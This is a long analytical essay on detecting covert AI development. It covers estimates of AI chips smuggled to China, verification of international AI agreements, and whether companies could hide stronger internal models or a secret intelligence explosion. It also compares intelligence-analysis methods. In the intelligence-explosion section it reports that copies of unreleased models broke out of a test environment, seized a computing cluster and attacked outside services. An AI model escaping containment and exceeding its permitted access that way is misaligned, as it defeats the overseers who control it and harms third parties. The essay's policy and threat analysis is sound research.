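Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have sent many there anyway, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate how many from the small part of the trade that became public. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Add up the known cases.** Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases. US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites.
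2. **Allow for mistakes.** Courts haven't yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, the model assumes that equipment worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion did.
3. **Allow for cases nobody caught.** Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of the trade has come to light, with a median of 25%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The result is a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
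4. **Make a separate estimate from the Chinese end.** Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in China in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by a range of annual sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips each, and adds something for buyers who don't use sellers. This gives a median of about 700,000.
5. **Combine the two.** A weighted average, with more weight on the first estimate, gives a median of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

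The median is about a third of China's total computing capacity. The third step affects it by far the most. If 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the second step, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of about 160,000, 25% implies 520,000, and 10% implies 1.3 million. Nobody knows which rate is right, and smuggling chips may be easier or harder to hide than evading tax.

The final range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates makes the result more precise only if their errors are at least partly independent, and both estimates used some of the same news reports. Similar earlier estimates by the think tank CNAS and by ChinaTalk are weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

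Matching individual chips would be a better test. If investigators checked the serial numbers of chips on sale in China and found that a quarter came from known smuggling cases, those cases would account for roughly a quarter of the trade. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and economists have used it to estimate how many cartels escape detection. It would fail if known smugglers' chips were more likely than others to end up on the open market.

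In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, that amount would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this route alone could account for more than a quarter of the median estimate. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap supports the estimate but does not prove it.

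The gap was visible because the smugglers were hiding from only one of the two governments. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so importers there had little reason to lie to customs. C4ADS (2026), a study by an American research group, also used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutions. A covert state project could keep its purchases out of such records, and its buyers wouldn't need to advertise, unlike the sellers reporters found. The methods that reveal a black market are therefore likely to miss much of what a disciplined government buys.

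The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are not evidence of a covert project, because Chinese companies badly want these chips for ordinary business. We would expect a large black market whether or not the government was also building something in secret.

### How much could a state divert?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. The agreement would fail if either side could hide enough chips to race ahead, so the group estimated how many China could divert.

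Its answer, quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80% confidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the range would then be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 18 times the size of Horinger in August 2026.

The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, that both China and the United States carry out their plans competently, and that the United States fails to get "unambiguous evidence of violation". The United States could still strongly suspect a violation, so the estimate doesn't measure how much China could hide without anyone noticing. It also covers only the period of diversion, and a participant in the discussion adds that the 1.5 million figure doesn't account for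 the chance that somebody finds the project later.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5% and imagines China using it to train a military AI. He reports the group's calculation that it would take more than a decade for that AI to start improving itself explosively and give China a decisive advantage. The project would be slow because it would have so few chips compared with everyone else. Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that it couldn't make up the difference with better methods. One commenter asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that the agreement bans. Another compares 1.5 million H100-equivalents with a common estimate of the human brain's computing power and concludes that such a project would have far more than it needed. The plan's defenders reply that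 chips won't leak to a secret project, even though knowledge may.

The team that made the estimate is uncertain about it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

A project of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need at least 150 sites if none had more than 10,000. Each would be harder to find than one large site, but the project would have to hide many more of them. If every site had a 1% chance of discovery, there would be only a 22% chance of all 150 staying hidden. If every site had a 5% chance, there would be almost no chance of that. These figures assume that each site's chance of discovery is independent of the others. A good shared cover story would improve the chances of staying hidden, but one defector who knows the full list of sites could expose them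 all. Chips at different sites also can't exchange data as quickly as chips in one building, which makes it harder to train a single model on them.

### What an international agreement could add

Outsiders could see much more if states agreed to let them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for checking such agreements and found that most measures, such as cameras in declared data centres, apply to chips that inspectors already know about. Finding hidden chips gets less attention, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect that part of the checking to fail first.

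How thoroughly inspectors would have to search depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the proposals set a strict limit on the total number of calculations used to train a model, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach these two limits, assuming each H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ calculations |
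|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in a month, and it would look much like a supermarket from above, so satellites alone could never check compliance with that limit. To exceed the highest limit in a reasonable time, a state would need a site large enough to risk being seen.

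Agreements to track chips from the factory could make up for the limits of satellite surveillance. CNAS (2025) suggests requiring exporters to notify the US government when controlled chips change hands, and adding software that lets an owner prove that a chip isn't in China. Silence would then be more informative, because if every honest owner can easily prove where a chip is, one who doesn't answer a request for its location is suspicious. But today's chips probably aren't secure enough to stop an owner from faking the location, so an answer would be weaker evidence than it seems.

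*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply data centres with the many specialised parts they need besides chips. It also proposes checking the design of declared buildings for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and inspecting suspicious sites. Inspections would be most useful for sites that look suspicious in satellite images but can't be identified from them. A right to inspect may go unused, though. Members of the treaty banning chemical weapons can demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, but none has ever done so.

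### Why research is harder to see than hardware

A state can make AI more capable by buying more chips or by finding better ways to train it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in one server and use about as much power as three or four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small in the world.

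The other half needed more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A covert project could therefore do much of its early research almost invisibly, but it would need a bigger cluster to find out which ideas were worth keeping. Outsiders would have the best chance of seeing the project at that stage.

Foreign intelligence services could also watch AI researchers. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to the most advanced AI, although the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. The services could notice if several well-known experts changed jobs or stopped publishing, as Flerov noticed in 1942 that nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. A halt in publishing is weaker evidence now than it was then, because AI companies already keep many of their findings secret for commercial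 reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one.

Eight of Scher's 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research are meant to find covert projects, and almost all of those eight depend on people. They include interviews, undercover operations and rewards for whistleblowers. There is a precedent for rewards in the US, where the financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, because an engineer who informs in a dictatorship risks more than losing a job.

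Such methods fit the historical record, because people exposed most earlier secret programs. But AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. If a project needs 200 people instead of 2,000, the yearly chance that somebody leaks is roughly a tenth as high, other things being equal. People can also copy AI systems and run smaller ones on ordinary computers, so watching the world's leading researchers would reveal less and less.

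Physical evidence of a covert AI project may not last. Inspectors in Syria found uranium particles 17 years after an air strike destroyed the reactor there, but once a state has removed the chips from a building, nothing comparable remains to show what they computed.

### When a project needs fewer chips

Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. If that number fell to a third of its previous value each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. The table shows how much seeing no traces would then lower the probability that a covert project exists, starting from 10%. The detection probabilities are invented, but they fall the way Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests.

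| H100-equivalents needed | Detection probability | Probability of a project after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.9% |

If observers with the same satellites and spies saw nothing in all four cases, they could justifiably be much less reassured in the last case than in the first. The prior probability of a covert project might also rise, since more states, and even companies, could afford one that needed only 1,000 chips.

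Silence also makes any project that does exist more likely to be a small one, just as it raised the chance that any network in Warren's case was waiting rather than active.

How strongly seeing no traces counts against a secret project depends on whether a small project could do anything important. A state that wants to overtake the leading companies has to catch rivals that improve their methods and buy more chips every year, so its project would probably still be large enough to see. A state that wants to reach a fixed level of ability, such as an AI that can design a dangerous weapon, has an easier task each year. Seeing no traces will therefore stop being good evidence against a merely dangerous project sooner than against one that is ahead of everyone else.

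People who discuss the AI Futures Project's plan disagree about how soon this will matter. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to find a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of progress in methods depends on a lot of computing power, which would keep small projects behind. A third points out that if both governments knew such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Alexander accepts that once researchers can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few computers.

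## Could a known AI company hide a much stronger system?

A known AI company could probably hide a much stronger system for weeks or months. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models with abilities that the public learned about only later. Satellite images and chip counts are little help, because the company's data centres would be visible and only its models' abilities would be hidden.

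Outsiders can safely assume that each company has some unreleased model, because companies have to train and test models before selling them. But they don't know how much stronger that model is than the company's public ones. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay from 2025, noted that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones.

That could change even if companies don't hold models back for longer. IFP, a US think tank, reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, internal models six weeks ahead of a company's public ones can complete tasks about 15% longer. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one week, the same six-week lead would let internal models complete tasks 64 times as long.

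### Would the effects be visible?

A common argument against a hidden system is that its owner would use it and everyone would see the results. The table lists results that might be visible and how a company could delay or disguise them.

| Possible sign | How to delay or disguise it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Release a weaker model trained to imitate the hidden one, or blame a delay on safety problems | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it |
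| Revenue | Keep selling weaker models, or sell quietly to a few firms, such as hedge funds | OpenAI and Anthropic, both planning to sell shares, wanted to show investors fast growth |
| Scientific results | Hold them back, or release a few at a time | OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day |
| Staff behaviour | Tell few people, and move the others to different teams instead of dismissing them | Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the automation of AI research |
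| Security | Tighten it gradually and blame ordinary hackers | Anthropic and OpenAI moved a change of encryption from several years away to early 2027 |
| Contact with government | Brief officials in private | The NSA issued a warning three days before the companies explained it |

As with other hidden actors, a company has less reason to hide an ability if it would lose a lot by waiting. A better chatbot earns nothing until customers can use it, so a long delay is costly. Credit for a mathematical proof goes only to whoever publishes first. But a company that discovers how to break a widely used cipher gains little by publishing the method and could do great harm. The lack of a new product is therefore better evidence against a hidden chatbot than the lack of a published attack is against a hidden ability to break encryption.

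Companies can also reveal that an ability exists without letting people use it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. Investors could see from this that OpenAI was ahead, and governments that it was being careful. A company that can get these benefits without a full release has less reason to hide a strong model completely.

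One company's announcement can prompt a rival to release a result of its own. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a decades-old conjecture related to the P versus NP problem about which calculations are hard. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. OpenAI's result was slightly weaker, so it probably hadn't copied Anthropic's. Either OpenAI already had a proof, or its model produced one within hours. In both cases, anyone judging OpenAI by what it had published up to the day before would have underestimated it.

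### How far behind was the public?

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. A month later, according to Fortune (2026), a draft announcement turned up in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public. The company then confirmed that some customers were testing the model and called it "a step change". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes a "striking leap" in test scores.

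Before the leak, an outsider could have guessed that Anthropic was training a new model but had little reason to expect such a large improvement. Early customers knew more. Anthropic had already drafted the announcement, so the mistake probably brought the news forward by less than two weeks.

| What the company had | Earliest known date inside the company | When the public learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
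| Mythos Preview | 24 February | 26 March (leak), 7 April (system card) | 30 days, 42 days |
| OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | 23 September | 6 October | 13 days |
| OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | 23 November | Under a day |
| Weaknesses in current encryption | "Recent months" | 5 December | Unknown, probably a month or more |

All of these are minimum figures. Anthropic must have been training Mythos Preview before February. The dates for OpenAI's two proofs come from the names of the files linked in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and his later post. Those dates may show when somebody finished each paper rather than when the model found the proof.

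The table also leaves out secrets that are still hidden, so it can't show how long the longest lag is.

### What could outsiders have known about the encryption discoveries?

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld the methods and the exact dates. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

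Public clues had been appearing for months. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. OpenAI's 372 mathematical results followed in October, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers were worried about what further advances might reveal. By then it was reasonable to think that a company might soon find a serious weakness, though nothing showed that one had.

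On 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back at least one bombshell in cryptography. He was much less sure what it was, because people might have garbled the details as they passed them on. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had specific information about a theoretical breakthrough that endangered no system in use, and that he had also heard rumours of more dangerous discoveries. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about the companies' mathematics had proved correct.

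The theoretical breakthrough, a method for attacking lattice problems with a future quantum computer, came out on 30 November. Some of the new "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to resist such computers, relies on these problems. Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers beforehand. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a scrambled fingerprint of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone else used AI models to guess likely titles until one matched.

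This disclosure could easily have misled outsiders because it seemed to explain the rumours. Suppose an observer thought there was a 20% chance that current encryption had a hidden weakness. If rumours of a bombshell were 90% likely with such a weakness and 30% likely without one, hearing them would raise the probability to 43%. If the lattice result had an 80% chance of starting the same rumours by itself, learning of it would lower the probability to about 22%. That drop would be reasonable if the lattice result mattered only as an explanation for the rumours, but it was also new evidence that AI could find weaknesses in encryption. Aaronson's distinction between the two secrets was another reason to stay suspicious.

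The best clue came from the NSA, which on 2 December told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It mentioned AI companies' "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was unclear whether this meant Anthropic's lattice research. Two details suggested that it didn't. The NSA referred to several companies, and it left the lattice-based standards unchanged while urging people to adopt them, which would have made little sense if the lattice result had been its main worry.

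Other people who knew about the discoveries then confirmed that they were serious. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been "briefed on something" and told people to assume that two common types of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve, were affected. But the NSA's guidance still accepted a larger version of RSA as a stopgap, which was evidence against a complete break of RSA. So three days before the companies' statement, a careful reader could have inferred that a second, undisclosed discovery existed and roughly which systems it concerned.

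Such partial disclosures have downsides. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Officials who remember that week might prefer to stay silent next time until they can share more details.

### Why a lack of publications means little

Silence from an AI company is much weaker evidence than the missing fission papers were for Georgy Flerov, because AI companies routinely keep findings secret. If a company had a 95% chance of publishing nothing on a subject when it was hiding a breakthrough, and an 85% chance when it had none, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and silence would raise a 20% prior only to 22%. The figures used for Flerov's case raised the same prior to 69%.

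A gap in one subject could be more revealing. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was publishing hundreds of results across mathematics. If those results had covered every topic close to factoring large numbers but not factoring itself, whose difficulty protects RSA encryption, an outsider might have wondered why. But the model could have failed at factoring, so the gap would still have been weak evidence. Such a gap is even weaker evidence now that both companies openly restrict such findings, because people expect them to publish nothing on factoring whether or not they have found anything.

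A company has at least the capabilities it publishes, and may have more. A week before the joint statement, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that no one had yet publicly shown that AI could break widely used encryption. That was true, but it was no reason to think the companies had found no weaknesses.

### Could AI rapidly improve itself in secret?

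An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that one company might go through one secretly, and calls this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

A company would have several reasons to keep a much stronger system secret. Publicity might push rivals to race harder, help a hostile state decide what to steal, or lead the company's own government to shut the project down or take it over. The government might also want secrecy, to keep a military advantage. The company would also need publicity less, because its best models would be doing research instead of serving customers.

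AI workers would make the secret easier to keep. They can't go home and talk to their families, and the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of them, so the project would need fewer of the kind of people who exposed earlier secret programs. Other AI systems could watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing. The secret work might also last only a few months, and the company would have built most of the data centres before it started.

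The essay also considers objections:

- **Customers.** Training a powerful model might require feedback from many users, so the company would have to keep its public models up to date.
- **Investors.** They like to see growth in users and revenue. The essay takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the likely cost, and points out that private investors have paid for a $54 billion gas project. But this is only the middle of a range from $70 million to $2 trillion, so the cost could be trivial or far beyond any private company.
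- **Staff.** Many employees would notice that research was speeding up, and some might warn the public.
- **Spies.** If a rival state would find out anyway, a government has less reason to insist on secrecy.

The last objection is the weakest if the question is whether the *public* would know, because a foreign intelligence service that discovered the project might keep quiet, as Israel and the United States did for months about Syria's reactor.

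Staff are a bigger obstacle, and the events of 2026 suggest they would be hard to silence completely. Aaronson heard about the cryptographic discoveries before the companies announced them, and employees wrote in their letter that companies were close to fully automating AI research. But IFP points out that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims. A commenter on the essay thinks a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model at work or internal correspondence. Without proof, the warning might sound like the usual exaggeration about AI. The same commenter worries that a company could stage false leaks so that nobody believed a real one, but offers no good evidence that any company has done so.

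Another commenter doubts that a hidden lead would be worth so much, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. That is a good reason to doubt a huge commercial advantage, but it is less reassuring about abilities such as hacking, where being slightly better than the defenders may be enough.

Accidents could also expose a secret project. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A company running thousands of stronger systems with less human supervision would risk more incidents like this, and the victims would have no reason to keep its secret.

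Outside tests can't settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun. IFP reports that Anthropic's own measurements showed faster progress with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Independent testers can normally test only the models a company makes available to them. If a company kept releasing models on its usual schedule while its internal progress accelerated, outsiders would see sudden jumps, each some time after the company had made the progress internally.

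A secret explosion lasting years therefore seems unlikely, given how quickly rumours spread in 2026, but one lasting a few months is more plausible. The public would probably hear that something was happening, but might not learn what it was in time to respond.

### What do companies have to disclose?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They don't have to publish that report for a model they use only internally, but they must regularly send a state emergency agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so state officials could know about a dangerous internal model that the public had never heard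 of.

The Act also bars developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. This whistleblower protection doesn't cover every engineer who might notice that research had sped up, or give anyone a general right to publish the company's files. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it too reveals little about a model that a company never releases.

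Companies also set their own rules for what they disclose. Under Anthropic's safety policy, its regular risk reports will cover internal models if the company decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Its February report seems to have come out on the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, and some readers later asked whether the report should have mentioned the model. Outsiders can't easily check such a decision, because it depends on what the company knew about the model at the time.

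In 2026 IFP was still urging Congress to pass laws on whistleblower protection, incident reporting and openness about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. If companies also had to publish regular test results for their best internal model, the absence of a report of a much stronger system would be much more informative. If a company with such a system had an 80% chance of obeying the law, a reporting period without one would lower a 20% prior probability that the system exists to about 5%.

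## How should a rumour of a secret AI project be assessed?

A rumour of a secret AI project often starts from a few facts that other explanations fit equally well, such as a guarded building or a scientist who has stopped publishing. Intelligence agencies teach a method for comparing such explanations. In experiments it hasn't made people more accurate, but several of its steps are worth keeping if analysts also assign each explanation a prior probability.

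### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seemed good enough. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, sets out eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people who think differently from one another.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and evidence that is missing.
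3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one item of evidence at a time, mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The most likely is probably the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.
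6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought the third step was perhaps the most important because it shows which evidence is diagnostic. He also suggested optionally writing in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row then gives a likelihood ratio.

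In the second step, the analyst lists what she should see if the hypothesis is true. If she doesn't see something on the list, she asks whether it hasn't happened, nobody could observe it, somebody is hiding it, or nobody has looked for it. It is best to write the list before examining the evidence, because an analyst who has written that a secret AI site would need new power lines can't easily decide, after finding none, that power lines never mattered.

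Heuer warned against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. Instead, the analyst should ask:

- Does the foreign government know about the source of the evidence?
- Could it have manipulated the information?
- Did it have the motive, the opportunity and the means to deceive?
- What would the deception have cost, and what would it have gained?

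An analyst can also note beside each item of evidence how easily somebody could have hidden or faked it. Heuer allowed analysts to reject deception once a systematic search had found no evidence of it. But he didn't say how probable they should consider deception before the search, and without such a figure an analyst can keep suspecting it for as long as she likes.

### What happened when researchers tested the method

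In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH, after half a day's training, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the right answer was a tribe with a probability of 46%.

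| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. ACH made analysts pay more attention to which evidence was diagnostic, but far fewer used the population shares, which were the priors. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it in practice. With so few analysts, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

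The analysts' lists of future signs were not very useful either. Eighteen of those using ACH named 68 signs between them, but 27 of these could have counted for or against their conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

The same analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Statistical recalibration can correct this. For example, someone who gives three rival theories 60%, 50% and 40% can subtract 16.7 points from each, which leaves 43.3%, 33.3% and 23.3%. Recalibrating the analysts' answers this way cut their average error by 35%, and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging reduces error even for random guesses, because it moves extreme answers towards the middle, but averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking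 of the tribes, which doesn't happen with random guesses.

Later experiments had similar results. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into smaller steps. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with related pieces of evidence, but recalibrating and averaging their probability estimates improved accuracy substantially. ACH users tended to treat two items that always occurred together as independent, much as analysts overestimated how many sources they had on Iraq.

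These tasks supplied exact percentages, which real analysts rarely get. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore tested ACH with vaguer evidence. It asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether gang members or street artists had painted graffiti, using evidence that included claims from informants of varying reliability. The ACH group's probabilities were no more consistent than the control group's. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that ACH's table didn't reduce confirmation bias among 161 people at a British university, but a table with the hypotheses down the side did. In the paper's second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so ACH may be designed to address a bias that many analysts don't have.

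These experiments didn't test everything that ACH is supposed to do. The tribe task listed all the hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of new ones, and failing to do that was a large part of what went wrong over Iraq. The prisoner in the task had also taken a truth serum, which ruled out deception. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* defends such techniques on the grounds that they force analysts to state their reasoning and examine alternatives. That is a real benefit, but an analyst can state her reasoning clearly and still combine the evidence wrongly. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* urges agencies to abandon the idea that an imperfect technique is better than nothing.

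Brief training in probability has done better. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson. Before it, 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, and afterwards 83% did. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that less than an hour's training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend combining forecasting methods with structured techniques.

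The rule in step 5 is especially bad for judging hidden actors. If a theory says that a project has concealed itself perfectly, missing evidence is never inconsistent with it, so it ranks at least as high as the ordinary explanation, however far-fetched it is. Bayes' rule avoids this because it requires a separate prior for perfect concealment, and that prior is usually small. It makes sense to keep Heuer's other steps, write probabilities in the table, and replace the fifth step with Bayes' rule.

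### The military complex in Beijing

Webster's suggestion that a military complex in Beijing could hide an AGI data centre relies on a Financial Times report of 30 January 2025, which Straight Arrow News summarises in *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Satellite images showed about 100 cranes at the site and underground facilities connected by tunnels. Signs banned drones and photography, a checkpoint blocked the back of the site, and the authorities had closed nearby hiking trails. According to Construction Briefing (2025), a former US intelligence official expected a new command centre to replace the Cold War one in the Western Hills outside Beijing.

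Webster agrees that the complex is probably a hardened command centre but thinks it may also house an AI data centre. A military site gives China an excuse for heavy security. The complex has room to expand, and a nearby lake could cool a data centre and partly hide its heat. Webster also argues that China would want its chips in one place, because moving data between distant sites slows down training.

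The first step is to make the hypotheses precise enough to test. "AGI data centre" could mean anything from a few racks of servers to the largest computing site in the world. Suppose the possibilities are:

- **A frontier AI site**, with at least 500,000 H100-equivalents, about six times as many as Huawei's Horinger site had in August 2026.
- **A command centre with ordinary computing**, such as servers for communications, intelligence and perhaps some military AI.
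- **A command centre with little computing** beyond what any large office needs.

The second and third include other kinds of military headquarters. Asia Times quotes Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, who thought the site looked more like an administrative organisation or a large training base than a nuclear bunker.

Guards and tunnels barely help distinguish these hypotheses, because China would guard and bury a command centre anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Yuquan Shan Mountain* (2000) describes the existing command centre in the Western Hills as hardened and underground, and Chinese state television reported in 2017 that the centre's headquarters was 100 metres down. A similar argument arose in 2011 about China's "Underground Great Wall", reportedly 3,000 miles of tunnels for its nuclear forces. Phillip Karber of Georgetown University asked why China needed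 so many tunnels if it had only about 300 warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) replied that a government afraid of attack might well build them to protect a small force. The tunnels were therefore weak evidence of a large hidden arsenal.

The site's size isn't strong evidence for an AI project either. Webster compares its 1,500 acres with a 92-acre campus that Meta plans to build. A data centre that size would fill only 6% of the complex, so China would still need another reason to build the rest. The lake shows that a data centre is possible there, but the lake would be there whatever China was building.

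The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the method. They slightly favour Webster because they make guards and tunnels a little more likely at an AI site.

| Observation | Frontier AI site | Command centre, ordinary computing | Command centre, little computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, a checkpoint and a ban on photography | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Underground construction | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
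| No public sign of large-scale AI computing | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| *If somebody searched:* a power supply of at least 500 megawatts | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The first two rows together have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 in favour of an AI site, which would raise a 1% probability to about 1.15%. The third row slightly more than cancels this out. Its effect is modest because Webster called his search for data centre infrastructure preliminary and non-specialist, so he could easily have missed something.

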